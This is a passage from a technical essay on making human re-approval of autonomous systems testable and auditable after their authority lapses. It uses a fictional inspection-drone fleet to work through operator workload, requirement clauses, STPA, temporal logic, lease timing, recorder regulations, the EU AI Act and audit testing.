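| Chance of waiting over 2 minutes 15 seconds, with only eight drones | 1% | 12% |

The last row matters because a drone can hover for three minutes, so a 45-second review that starts more than 2 minutes 15 seconds into that time ends too late. Part of the improvement in the right-hand column comes from the drones doing less work. They make about 53 requests an hour instead of 64, because the clock for the next permission doesn't start while they wait.

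The simple formula still shows how sensitive waiting times are to small changes in decision time when an operator is busy. At 64 requests an hour, if each decision takes 50 seconds instead of 45, the mean wait rises from three minutes to nearly seven. If each takes a minute, the operator cannot keep up. An operator who spends only 20 seconds on each request cuts the wait to 11 seconds, the same as with 16 requests an hour at 45 seconds each. A manager who looked only at waiting times might praise this operator, who could be approving requests without reading them.

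Both calculations assume that requests arrive independently, which is false when the drones share a radio mast. If one link failure stops all eight drones, eight requests may arrive together when the link returns. The operator reviews the first immediately, but the last waits for seven other reviews, which take 7 × 45 seconds, or 5 minutes 15 seconds. If the link was down for one minute, the drones can hover for only two more minutes, so the operator has time for only two full decisions, even with an average workload of 20%.

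### Designing requests that people can judge

The most direct remedy is to make fewer and better requests. In the hospital with 38,409 alerts, changing the alerts for a single drug pairing could have affected nearly half of them. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 alerts in primary care after screening had reduced the number of unimportant ones. Doctors accepted 40%, compared with 8% to 12% in the two hospitals. This suggests screening may help, though the settings differed too much to credit it with the whole difference. People can still dismiss alerts that matter. Reviewers judged 32% of a sample of overrides inappropriate, though the sample came from the 62 providers who overrode alerts most often.

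The drone company can look for the places and times that cause most false alarms, such as the hill that blocks the link on every flight. The combination of cameras and 30-minute permissions described earlier produces about 21 requests an hour. These requests would take up 26% of the operator's time, with a mean wait of 16 seconds in the simple queue. This seems better than 64 scheduled checks, provided the cameras work as well as assumed.

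Staggering the expiry times also helps. If all eight drones take off at 10:00, their permissions all end at 10:30 and the last request waits more than five minutes. If the permissions end 3 minutes 45 seconds apart, the operator can finish each review long before the next is due. With 7.5-minute permissions, no request would have to wait if the expiry times were perfectly evenly spaced, because the operator would have 56 seconds for each 45-second decision. But with only 11 seconds to spare, one unexpected alarm would delay the next three requests. The argument for staggering is based on arithmetic, with some indirect support from the finding that drivers respond about half a second faster when they can anticipate a request. Staggering doesn't help when a failed mast stops every drone at once.

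After such a failure, the operator could save time by grouping the requests. Suppose the operator spends 20 of the 45 seconds for each request checking facts that all eight flights share, such as the weather, the airspace and the state of the mast. If the operator checks these once and then spends 25 seconds on each corridor, all eight decisions take 3 minutes 40 seconds instead of six minutes.

The operator can check shared facts together but should decide on each corridor separately, because grouping can hide differences. A single "Approve all" button for all eight flights would be quicker still, but the operator could easily miss a crane beside one line among seven clear corridors. On the earlier figures, at least one of the eight corridors is more likely than not to have changed after 30 minutes. The hospital software had a similar fault. It treated patients with the same drug pairing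 alike and missed facts that made the pairing safe for some of them. The screen should put any corridor that looks different at the top.

A minimum display would prevent the operator from approving a flight without the facts needed to judge it. For each drone, it should include:

- why the permission ended
- what has changed since the last approval
- a current picture of the route, with the time somebody or something recorded it
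- the exact actions, limits and end time
- what the drone will do without an answer, and when

The evidence for this list is mostly indirect. The false alarms at the teaching hospital illustrate the risk of requests that ignore the particular case. A sound should accompany the request, since drivers responded more slowly to purely visual signals. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers didn't respond faster when signals showed them where the hazard was, but noted that such signals might still help them respond better. The company should therefore test its display first by whether operators make the right decision, and then by how quickly they make it.

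Silence should still count as refusal, but only after a request that is hard to miss. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simulated car whose driver was sometimes allowed to sleep. When the car needed the driver, it raised the backrest and announced that automation would end in 30 seconds. A warning tone sounded every five seconds and became continuous for the last five. The car then came to a standstill. This setup combines a prominent request with a safe result if nobody responds, though stopping on a busy road would be more dangerous than stopping in a simulator.

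Refusal by default works only as well as the fallback. About a quarter of the exits in the later insulin pump trial happened overnight, when the person who would have to take over was probably asleep. Refusal is easier to justify for the drones because they can fly home by themselves. It also spares the operator from rushing. If the link returns with two minutes of hovering left, the operator can check the shared facts in 20 seconds and then consider four corridors properly, while the other four drones fly home.

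## Writing a requirement that can be tested

Suppose the drone company starts with this rule: "A human shall re-approve operation after loss of authority." A tester cuts a drone's link. The drone continues inspecting its corridor, and 20 minutes later a manager taps "OK" on a phone. This satisfies the rule as written, so the tester has no grounds to fail the drone.

The tester can't determine from that sentence what counts as losing authority, how soon the drone must stop, or whether the manager had any right to approve the flight. Even "after" is vague. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes three times when software can check authority: when a job starts, each time the job needs access to something, and before it delivers its results. A drone that checked only at take-off would miss every lapse in flight. The paper treats the choice of when to check as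 a governance decision, so whoever writes the requirement should make it instead of leaving it to a programmer.

A testable version needs eight clauses, with blanks for things that somebody can observe or measure:

| Clause | What the vague sentence leaves open | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which events end the authority | Authority lapses when [event], according to [sensor, timer or message] |
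| Deadline | How soon the system must stop | Within [time] of the lapse, the system must reach [fallback state] |
| Permitted actions | What it may do while it waits | Until reauthorisation, it may only [list] |
| Entitled approver | Which human | After [kind of lapse], only [role] may reauthorise it |
| Information shown | Whether the human could judge the request | The approver must see [facts], none older than [age] |
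| Validity | What the approval covers, and for how long | The approval covers [actions] for [duration], counting from [event] |
| No answer | What happens if nobody responds | Without a valid approval within [time], the system must [action] |
| Record | How anyone can check afterwards | The log must contain [items] |

### Four ways an approval can be unsafe

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards in systems that people and software control, can help an author filling in these blanks look beyond approvals given by mistake. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* lists four ways a control action, such as a command to brake, can be unsafe. The controller may fail to give it, give it when it is dangerous, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or apply it too long.

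The analyst describes each unsafe action by naming the controller, the type of error, the action, the context and the resulting hazard. The context has to be the actual state of the world, such as "while a crew is at pylon 7", not what the operator believes. Reversing the description then gives a constraint on the controller. The method treats people the same way as other controllers, so it works for an operator's approval.

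The duration error applies only to actions that have a duration. Pressing "Approve" takes an instant, but the permission it creates may last for 30 minutes, so the last two rows of this table concern the permission:

| Error | Example for the drones | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The operator doesn't answer while a hovering drone's battery runs down | The drone flies home after three minutes without a valid approval |
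| Wrongly given | The operator approves a pass at pylon 7 while a crew is working there | The crew's supervisor must also agree, and the approval covers only the listed passes |
| Given at the wrong time | An approval reaches the drone after a further lapse | The drone rejects approvals that predate its latest lapse |
| Stopped too soon | Permission ends while the drone is close to the wires | Backing away never needs permission |
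| Applied too long | Permission continues after the crew has moved to another pylon | Every permission has an end time, and the drone checks for people before each pass |

The handbook advises listing such errors even where a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may fail. A missing approval is therefore listed as unsafe even though the drone can fly home by itself. Listing it also shows why that safeguard is needed.

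The next stage of STPA is to look for causes. An operator might approve a pass near a crew because the picture is old, or because they misread a scene in which the crew is visible. The clause on information is based on these causes. The handbook also warns about controllers who assume that an earlier command worked. If an operator revokes a permission and the message never arrives, the operator may send a crew into a corridor where the drone is still inspecting. The drone should therefore report which permission it is following, and the console shouldn't show the corridor as free just because somebody pressed "Revoke".

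### Two properties in temporal logic

A clause in ordinary English can still be ambiguous. Temporal logic, a mathematical notation for statements about the order of events, removes many ambiguities but is easy to get wrong. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) describes a compromise in which engineers write requirements in restricted English using a NASA tool called FRET. One NASA example divides a sentence about an autopilot into fields for the condition (altitude hold is on), the component (the autopilot), the timing (always) and the response (maintain altitude). FRET can turn such a sentence into a formula.

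For the drones, let *r* mean that the software commands a restricted action, such as inspecting or approaching a pylon. Backing away, returning and landing aren't restricted. Two properties cover most of what the company wants.

The *coverage* property is that a valid permission covers every restricted action at the moment it happens. If *v* means that such a permission is in force, the formula is

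**G** (*r* → *v*).

**G** means "at every moment", and the arrow means "implies".

The *freshness* property is that, after a lapse, no restricted action occurs until a permission issued after that lapse exists. If *n* means that the drone holds such a permission, the formula is

**G** (*lapse* → (¬*r* **W** *n*)).

The sign ¬ means "not". **W** is a weak form of "until" that can be satisfied even if no new permission comes. The ordinary "until" of temporal logic requires the permission to arrive eventually, so a drone that lost its link, flew home and stayed there would fail the test.

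*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) includes a similar guarantee for software agents, whose expired permissions never count towards authorisation. But coverage alone isn't enough, because an approval can predate a lapse and still be unexpired.

Writing the formulas also forces the author to decide which interruptions are lapses. For example, the drones may make close passes only while their position error is small. If a large error counts as a lapse, freshness rules out automatic recovery. If a small error is instead a condition of the permission, coverage stops the pass when the error grows and allows it again when it shrinks. Either choice is defensible, but the trigger clause has to state which one applies.

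### An approval that crosses an expiry

In the earlier example, a repair crew interrupted a flight at 10:12, and the operator then approved passes at pylons 7 and 8 until 10:24. Suppose the pass at pylon 8 is unfinished as 10:24 approaches. The right-hand column shows what changes if the drone numbers each period of authority, adding one at every lapse.

| Time | Event | Without numbers | With numbers |
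|---|---|---|---|
| 10:23:50 | The operator and the crew's supervisor approve an extension until 10:30, but the network delays the message | The approval contains only the pass and the end time | The approval also quotes the current period, 42 |
| 10:24:00 | The permission expires, and the drone backs away and heads home | The drone keeps no record that would exclude the extension | The drone moves to period 43 |
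| 10:24:20 | The operator assumes that the extension failed and tells the supervisor that pylon 8 is free | The crew sets off | The crew sets off |
| 10:24:40 | The approval arrives | The end time is still ahead, so the drone turns back towards pylon 8 | The numbers don't match, so the drone rejects the approval and continues home |

With no numbers specified, the drone satisfies coverage, at least if "valid" means only that the approval lists the pass and hasn't expired. It violates freshness because the operator issued the approval ten seconds before the lapse.

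The numbers work only if the console copies them from the drone's reports. If the console incremented the number itself, it could put 43 on an approval that the operator gave before the lapse. The drone must also keep its number through restarts and between flights. Trencséni (2026), in *PaxosLease Revisited*, similarly requires each computer competing for temporary control of a shared resource to keep a restart counter in permanent storage, so that it never reuses an old number.

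The two systems should handle cancellations differently. Trencséni found that if a cancellation identified only the owner, and not the numbered grant, an old message could cancel a newer grant and let two computers take control at once. If a late revocation ends a drone's newer permission, the only loss is usually a flight, so the drone should obey every revocation, whatever its number.

Airliners have had this problem with old messages. In 2017 the Iridium satellite network kept attempting to deliver controllers' text messages for up to 24 hours. NBAA (2017), the US business aviation association, reported that one aircraft changed altitude on a clearance meant for a flight it had made nearly 24 hours earlier. OPSGROUP, which shares information among flight operators, describes what appears to be the same case. A communications unit failed on an Alaska Airlines flight. A reset on the next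 flight restored the unit, but it did not detect that the waiting message was old.

NBAA says pilots could see the messages' time stamps, but IFALPA's *Potential CPDLC Message Delivery Latency* (2017), a bulletin from the international pilots' federation, says crews could not see when a controller had sent a message. As a temporary fix, Iridium planned to discard messages more than 4.5 minutes old. This would stop a day-old clearance, but an equivalent filter on the drones would accept the extension, which was only 50 seconds old when it arrived.

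### Leases and clocks

The drone permissions resemble *leases* in distributed computing. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) defines a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited period. Gray and Cheriton designed leases for computers that keep local copies of files. For example, a workstation that obtains a ten-second lease on a program can reuse its copy five seconds later without asking the server. If somebody installs a new version, the server waits until every leaseholder agrees or the leases run out. An unreachable workstation can therefore delay the update by only a few seconds.

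The drone company also needs to be able to tell that a drone's permission has ended when the drone sends no message. The console can assume this once the lease has run out, but that is safe only if the drone's countdown ends no later than the console's.

Suppose the operator grants ten minutes and the approval takes 50 seconds to arrive. If the drone starts counting on receipt, it can keep inspecting for 50 seconds after the console's count has ended. Expiry therefore has to count from issue. Gray and Cheriton calculate the holder's usable time as

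*t*<sub>holder</sub> = max(0, *t*<sub>server</sub> − *d* − *ε*),

where *d* is the time to deliver and process the message and *ε* is an allowance for clock error. In this case the drone would have about 9 minutes 10 seconds.

The drone may not know *d*. *Nerio* (2011), a paper on choosing a leader among computers, avoids this problem by having the holder count its time from when it made its request, and Trencséni uses the same rule. The request always comes before the grant, so a delay can shorten the holder's time but never extend it. The drone should start counting even earlier, from when it took the picture that the operator judged.

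Experienced programmers get this wrong. Trencséni audited two database systems he had helped write, and found that some computers began their countdown when a message arrived. That was safe only if delivery took less than half a second, a limit nobody had documented. *LeaseGuard* (Davis, Demirbas and Deng, 2025) reports that message delays can cause out-of-date reads in HashiCorp's version of Raft, a method for keeping copies of data consistent. Lease bugs that users reported in HashiCorp's version in 2016 were still open when Davis and colleagues wrote the paper.

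Clock drift matters much less than delay. Suppose each clock can gain or lose 50 parts per million. Over 30 minutes, or 1,800 seconds, that is

1,800 × 0.00005 = 0.09 seconds.

The dangerous combination is a slow clock on the drone and a fast one at the console. If both have the maximum error, the drone's permission could last 0.18 seconds too long. Trencséni's general condition is

*D*<sub>holder</sub>(1 + *ρ*) ≤ *D*<sub>granter</sub>(1 − *ρ*),

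where each *D* is a timer's length and *ρ* is the maximum drift rate. With 1,800 seconds at the console, the drone's timer should run for no more than 1,799.82. *T-Lease* (2021) divides the margin by lengthening the granter's term and shortening the holder's. Either way, the 50-second delay is more than 500 times the drift of one clock.

A wrongly set clock can cause a larger error. Airways New Zealand's *Latency Monitor Reject Analysis* (2020) covers Airbus aircraft that reject controllers' messages if they appear more than 300 seconds late. The aircraft rejected 101 of 116,377 messages, ten of them because of errors in the aircraft's own time source. The drones should therefore use timers that measure elapsed time, which are unaffected by resetting the clock. Gray and Cheriton note that leases can work this way, without synchronised clocks, if the drift has a known limit.

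Even with accurate timers, a program may check its permission, stall and then act after the permission has expired. In a critique of a locking method, Kleppmann (2016) points out that programs sometimes pause for minutes while they clear memory. Checking again just before the action doesn't solve this, because the pause can fall between the check and the action. His remedy is to issue a higher number with each new permission. If one program receives number 33 and stalls, another can receive 34 and write to a file. The storage server then refuses any later write carrying 33.

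The final check belongs in the component that carries out the action, which for the drone is the flight controller. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) similarly proposes that a software agent's approval must still be current when its action takes effect. A close pass takes longer than writing to a file, so the flight controller should also not start a pass that it can't finish before the permission ends.

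### What formal checking can prove

A *model checker* is a program that searches the possible sequences of events in a simplified model for one that breaks a stated property. Trencséni and two colleagues published PaxosLease in 2012 without using one. When Trencséni later ran one, he found that the original rules could give two computers control at the same time. One failure took a sequence of 39 states to appear, which helps explain why nobody had noticed it by reading the rules.

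His checks explored more than five billion distinct states but covered at most two computers competing for a lease and three granting it. Only the timing arithmetic has a complete mechanical proof. He compared the old systems' source code with the model but did not reproduce the failures in the running programs. Similarly, if the drone company checked a model of two drones, it would have good evidence about the rules and weaker evidence about eight real drones with a shared mast. NASA also connects FRET to tools that check programs as they run, which can help find differences between the model and the software.

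People still have to judge whether the model describes the right things. A checker can establish that no restricted action follows a lapse without a new permission, but not whether somebody left a dangerous action off the restricted list, whether three minutes is long enough, or whether the operator looked at the picture. A drone that never takes off satisfies both properties, so the company needs a further clause requiring valid approvals to take effect.

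### The finished drone requirement

The fictional company chose the numbers below based on the intervals and fallback states from earlier sections. Seven seconds after its link dropped, the drone in the opening test would fail clause 2.

1. Trigger: The drone's authority lapses when its time runs out, it leaves its corridor, the operator revokes permission, it receives no valid message from the console for five seconds, it detects a person in the corridor, it loses its satellite fix, or its software restarts. A position error above 2.0 metres only suspends close passes, but the third suspension in one flight is a lapse. The drone adds one to its period number at every lapse.
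2. Deadline: Within two seconds of a lapse, the drone must stop inspecting and stop approaching wires, pylons and people. Unless an entitled person reauthorises it, it must land within two minutes of losing its satellite fix, three minutes of a revocation, seven minutes of an expiry or ten minutes of any other lapse. If lapses overlap, the earliest deadline applies.
3. Permitted actions: Until reauthorisation, the drone may only back away from danger, avoid obstacles, fly to its pad or a checked landing site, and land. After losing contact or detecting a person, it may also hover for up to three minutes.
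4. Entitled approver: The flight's operator may reauthorise it. If people are in the corridor, their supervisor must also agree. If an airspace controller ended the flight, the controller must first release the airspace. If the same unexplained fault occurs twice, only the safety manager may approve another flight, after the drone has landed.
5. Information shown: Each approver must see why the authority lapsed, what has changed, a picture of the remaining route that the drone took after the lapse, the exact actions and limits, and what the drone will do without an answer, and when.
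6. Validity: An approval must quote the current period number and a single-use code for the exact passes, route, minimum distance and duration. It lasts for at most 30 minutes, less 0.2 seconds for clock error, which the drone counts from when it took the picture. It must end while the battery can still cover the return, the landing and five minutes in reserve. Before each pass, the flight controller must check the number, the code, the time left and the way ahead.
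7. No answer: If no valid approval arrives within the permitted hover, the drone must fly home or to a checked site and land. It must then stay on the ground until an entitled person authorises a new flight.
8. Record: The log must contain each lapse and its cause, the period number, the information on the screen, the approver's name, every approval, refusal and rejected message, and every restricted action that follows. The console may show a corridor as free only when the drone reports that it has landed or, if the drone is silent, when its last possible landing deadline has passed.
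9. Resumption: If an approval is valid and the way is clear, the drone must resume within five seconds of a separate start command, and must carry out only the approved actions.

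## Auditing re-approval

An auditor can check the drone company against the finished requirement. Records can show whether the drones obeyed it. They are weaker evidence of whether the operators really judged the requests they approved, so the auditor also has to run tests.

The auditor should start with what the drones did and work back to the approvals, because a list of approvals would omit any flight that resumed without one. The company should therefore supply a list of flights from a source other than the approval system, such as the battery chargers' records, and a list of every lapse, including those after which the drone flew home. The auditor also needs the version of the requirement that applied on each date, the staff rota and a list of the accounts that can approve flights.

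For each lapse, a usable record has seven fields:

| Field | What it should contain | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse and cause | The event, its time and the new period number | Whether the drone recognised the lapse |
| Time to fallback | When inspection stopped, and when the drone hovered, turned for home and landed | Whether it met its deadlines |
| Display | The exact request on the screen, with the picture and its age | Whether the approver could have judged the request |
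| Decision | The person, their role, the time and the answer, including refusals | Whether that person was entitled to decide |
| Software version | The versions on the drone and the console | Whether this was the system that somebody accepted for use |
| Permission issued | The actions, limits, end time, period number and code | Whether it came after the lapse |
| Actions taken | Every restricted action that followed, with its time and place | Whether the drone kept to the permission |

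In *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, the behavioural scientist Tsipursky recommends a similar record for software agents, including the version of the proposal the approver saw. He also advises companies to keep enough context to investigate a mistake without automatically storing raw biometric images. The drone company likewise needs to know which operator approved a flight, but it doesn't need to keep a scan of their face.

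### An approval entered ten seconds too early

Suppose the company's monthly summary for one drone lists a lapse, an approval and an approved resumption. The console and the drone each kept a log, using their own clocks:

| Time | Console log | Drone log |
|---|---|---|
| 10:29:20 | | Takes a picture of the route to pylons 11 and 12 |
| 10:29:50 | Operator approves both pylons until 10:44, quoting period 17 | |
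| 10:30:00 | | Permission expires, period 18 begins and inspection stops |
| 10:30:20 | | Receives the approval and changes its state to "authorised" |
| 10:30:23 | Operator sends the start command | |
| 10:30:24 | | Receives the start command and turns back towards pylon 11 |

Neither log looks wrong by itself. The console log records a named operator approving two passes with a recent picture, and the drone's log records a lapse followed by an approval and a start command. The auditor finds the approval that the drone relied on and compares the time the operator entered it with the time of the drone's latest lapse. In this case, the operator entered it ten seconds before the lapse. The period numbers don't match either, so the drone should have rejected the approval. The picture is also too old, because the requirement is for one taken after the lapse.

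The start command shows that the operator approved the flight before 10:30:00, even if the console's clock was slow, as the company might argue. The command's arrival time on the drone's clock was one second later than its sending time on the console's clock. If the console's clock had been more than a second behind the drone's, the command would have arrived before the operator sent it. The operator therefore entered the approval no later than 10:29:51 by the drone's clock, unless somebody reset a clock between the approval and the start command.

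A better reply is that the start command was itself a new human decision, since the operator sent it after the lapse. The display record would help test this. If the screen showed only a "Start" button, without the reason for the lapse or a new picture, the operator didn't make the decision that the requirement calls for. Without that record, the auditor can't tell what the operator knew, but the drone still accepted an approval with the wrong number.

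This single case is enough to conclude that the drone doesn't reliably enforce the rule, even if the flight ended safely. The auditor should then search all the logs for other approvals that predate the latest lapse. If the console's entries for that minute had been missing, the auditor should instead report that the company couldn't show compliance. That finding is neither a pass nor proof that the drone resumed too early.

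### What the law requires cars to record

The UN rules for automated lane keeping already require part of such a record. Under the January 2023 text from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), every car with the system must carry a recorder that stores when the system switches on or off, when it issues a takeover request to the driver, and when a minimum risk manoeuvre begins. The recorder must log one of eight reasons for each takeover request, such as a planned event, a system failure or an unbuckled driver. It must give the time to within one second, and investigators must be able to identify the software version.

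The recorder's list of events covers the lapse, its cause and the next activation. It has no entry for the car stopping, so the recorder alone may not show how long the car took to reach its fallback state. The recorder also doesn't have to log who was in the driver's seat or what the display showed.

The European Commission's rules for fully automated vehicles, as adopted in 2022, require a recorder to log the start of the manoeuvre and the arrival at the final low-risk state as separate entries. The recorder must also log the vehicle's position, any request the vehicle sends to a remote operator and any input the operator sends back. In the Austin school bus case, such a recorder would have preserved the car's request and the agent's reply, but not necessarily the picture on the agent's screen.

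Three details of these rules affect how an auditor can use the records:

- Two devices that are each accurate to within a second can put events in the wrong order if the events are less than two seconds apart. The ten-second gap in the drone example is safe, but if an operator entered an approval one second before a lapse, the auditor would need the period numbers.
- A full recorder overwrites its oldest entries first. The Commission recommends room for 2,500 timestamps, to correspond to six months of use, which is about 14 a day. A car that generated 50 a day would fill the recorder in 50 days, so a car that kept losing its authority would also lose its evidence soonest.
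- When an investigator retrieves these entries alongside crash data, the Commission's rules replace the date and time with the interval from the crash trigger, to protect privacy. The order of events inside the car survives, but the investigator can no longer match them to a remote operator's log without another source for the time.

The broader UN regulation on automated driving, which may take effect in January 2027, also requires a recorder, according to UN News (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* summarises guidance under which the recorder would store activations, fallback responses and departures from the permitted operating conditions, as well as continuous measurements around events such as collisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters later moved this guidance into an annex of the regulation. An entry for leaving the permitted conditions is close to a direct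 record of a lapse. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, write that the data is for monitoring safety performance and investigating incidents, which may explain why the listed events concern the vehicle more than the person who let it continue.

### Oversight without reauthorisation in the EU AI Act

The EU's general law on AI has separate requirements for logging, oversight and retention. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include some used in employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The inspection drones may not be high-risk, because the infrastructure category covers safety components used to operate services such as the electricity supply, and the drones only photograph the lines.

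Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd: the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the article doesn't expressly require a record of who approved an action.

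Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and, where appropriate, stop them safely. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. They must keep the logs for at least six months. Agent Liability EU, a website on liability for AI agents, gives the same minimum. A company that deletes its logs after six months and has an annual audit may have lost half the year's evidence by the time of the audit.

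None of these three articles requires a new human decision before a system resumes after its authority lapses. They provide for stopping and suspension, but don't specify who may lift a stop or suspension, or on what evidence. The closest rule, in Article 14, requires two people, with some exceptions, to separately confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it. That rule covers approval of a single action and applies whether or not any authority has lapsed. An auditor therefore can't treat compliance with the Act as proof that a company has a reauthorisation procedure.

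Whether ordinary system logs satisfy Article 12 is debatable. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps, software versions and errors are not enough for work that people and AI share, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or the way people exercise oversight. Article 12 requires traceability "appropriate" to the system's purpose, which a company could read more narrowly than the paper does. The drone example supports the paper's practical point, since both logs recorded every message correctly but only a record of the display could establish what the operator was deciding when they pressed "Start".

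Most of these duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, the date in Article 12 is 2 August 2028. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists later dates for some systems, including August 2030 for certain systems intended for public authorities. Until the relevant date, an auditor can use the articles as a benchmark but shouldn't report a shortfall as a breach of them.

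### Making authority lapse on purpose

Logs from ordinary flights may contain few examples of the dangerous combinations, such as an approval arriving just after an expiry. The auditor can create them. The Commission's rules for fully automated vehicles take a similar approach by requiring test scenarios to include failures of any remote support that the vehicle depends on. For the drones, four tests cover most of the requirement:

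| Test | What the tester does | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the link | Blocks the radio at varied moments, including near wires and above a road | The drone is still inspecting seven seconds later |
| Let time run out | Holds back an approval that the operator gave before the expiry, then delivers it afterwards | The drone resumes |
| Restore the link briefly | Reconnects for two seconds and cuts the link again, several times | The drone resumes, or starts a fresh three-minute hover after each cut |
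| Leave a request unanswered | Arranges for the entitled operator not to respond | The drone hovers for more than three minutes, or somebody else approves the flight |

The seven seconds consist of five to detect the lost link and two to stop. The tester should measure them with a ground camera or a separate tracker, because the drone's own log may be wrong. If the drone's software wrongly treats its permission as still valid, it will probably record the drone's actions as authorised.

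The brief reconnection is a particularly useful test because it catches a drone that begins a new hover after every cut, which a clean cut would miss. Such a drone could drain its battery without ever resuming the inspection. To test the resumption clause, the tester should also give some valid approvals and check that the drone resumes within five seconds.

### How many tests are enough

If a drone resumes prematurely after a fraction *p* of lapses, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the tester needs enough trials that a rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce a clean result no more than 5% of the time:

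0.999<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

About 3,000 trials without a failure are therefore enough. Smaller tests support much weaker claims:

| Trials without a failure | Highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the tester had planned to allow one failure, the same claim would take about 4,740 trials. But a premature resumption usually has a cause that somebody can find and fix, and the count should restart after the fix because the software has changed.

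At ten minutes each, 3,000 flights would take 500 hours. Connecting the real flight computers to simulated sensors and radio links on a bench is more practical. Eight computers running at once would finish in under 63 hours. A smaller number of real flights can then show whether the bench behaves like the drones.

The trials need to be independent, and cutting the link 3,000 times at the same spot mostly tests that spot. If the tester instead divides the trials equally between four kinds of lapse, each kind gets only 750, and the rate for any one kind could plausibly be as high as 0.4%. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 for each kind separately would take about 12,000 trials.

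Random timing can also miss a fault that occurs only within a few seconds of the expiry. If the operator approves at a random moment in a 30-minute permission, the approval falls in the last ten seconds only once in 180 trials on average, or about 17 times in 3,000. The tester should therefore schedule many trials with approvals just before, during and just after the expiry. These trials are good for finding faults but can't be used to estimate how often the faults would occur in normal work.

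Even one premature resumption in every 1,000 lapses may be too many. If each of the fleet's 16 permissions an hour ended in a lapse, a year of 250 eight-hour days would include 32,000 lapses and, at that rate, 32 premature resumptions.

### Planting faulty requests

The induced lapses test the drone and its procedures. To test the operator's judgement, an auditor can mix requests the operator should refuse with ordinary ones. A planted request might have an old picture, list the wrong pylon, or show a repair crew on the route. The flight controller must be unable to act on approval of a planted request, so that a missed fault doesn't lead to a real flight. Somebody should tell the operator the result afterwards.

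Tsipursky proposes a related test in which a software agent presents a convincing purchase request and then quietly changes an important term. The company measures whether employees notice, whether the system cancels the original approval, whether the final purchase matches what the employee approved, and whether administrators can reconstruct the events. The test measures the employee's attention if the change comes before approval, but if it comes afterwards and the screen doesn't change, the employee has no chance to notice and the test measures only the software.

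Suppose the drone operators catch 40 of 50 planted faults, or 80%. The usual approximation for the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.11,

or 11 percentage points either way. The true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. Halving the margin would take 200 planted requests. If one operator catches 40 of 50 and another catches 35, the difference of ten points has a margin of about 17, so a manager shouldn't use it to rank them.

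An operator who receives 16 requests an hour sees 128 in an eight-hour shift. If the auditor planted faults in 2% of them, collecting 50 results would take about 20 shifts. Planting more would be quicker, but operators who expect frequent faults will probably look harder than they do in normal work. The auditor should also count how often operators refuse sound requests, because an operator who refused everything would catch every planted fault.

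The detection rate applies only to the kinds of fault in the test. If all 50 requests contained an obvious crane, a high score would be weak evidence that operators notice an old picture. If 9.5% of corridors change within 30 minutes, as assumed earlier, about 12 of the shift's 128 requests would involve a change. Even an operator who noticed 80% of these changes would miss two or three, though some of those might be harmless.

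### Signs of empty approval

An auditor can also look for patterns suggesting that people approve requests without judging them. Each pattern has an innocent explanation, so the auditor needs a further check before drawing a conclusion:

| Sign | Possible failure | Innocent explanation | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators approve almost everything | They no longer look for problems | Earlier checks remove most bad requests | Plant faulty requests, and see what happened when the corridor really had changed |
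| Decisions are faster than anyone could read the display | They approve by habit | They were already watching that corridor | Compare detection of planted faults in fast and slow decisions |
| The same flight gets repeated extensions | A short permission has become an open-ended one | Wind delayed the work, or the original period was too short | See whether each extension used a new picture and covered only the remaining work |
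| One account approves flights across several people's shifts | Staff share a login | The rota is wrong, or one person worked a double shift | Compare the login records with the rota and building access records |

As with the hospital alerts, a high approval rate alone proves little. The auditor can compare the drone approvals with other evidence of change, such as repair crews' schedules. If an operator approved a flight when the schedule put a crew in the corridor, the auditor should review that approval.

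Auditors should interpret decision speed with similar care. An operator who reads 240 words a minute would need 30 seconds to read a 120-word request, plus time to study the picture, so a four-second approval looks suspicious. But if the operator had opened the corridor's camera a minute earlier, they may already have known most of what was on the screen. The console should therefore log when the operator opened each picture as well as when the request appeared. A fixed minimum delay before the "Approve" button works would remove the suspicious times from the log, but it wouldn't make operators read the request.

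Fast decisions and repeated extensions may also result from an unmanageable workload, which disciplining the operator would not fix. Shared accounts are a failure whatever the reason for them, because nobody can establish who made a decision or whether that person was authorised to make it.

### Who audits, and who wrote the log

The company's own staff know the equipment and can check it often, but they may be reluctant to report a fault that would ground the fleet. The manufacturer understands the software better than anyone, though it has a reason to blame the operator. An outside auditor has less at stake in the result, but the company usually pays the fee and controls access to the records. It would be sensible for the company to check its logs every week or so, and for somebody outside its management to choose the samples and run the induced lapses and planted requests.

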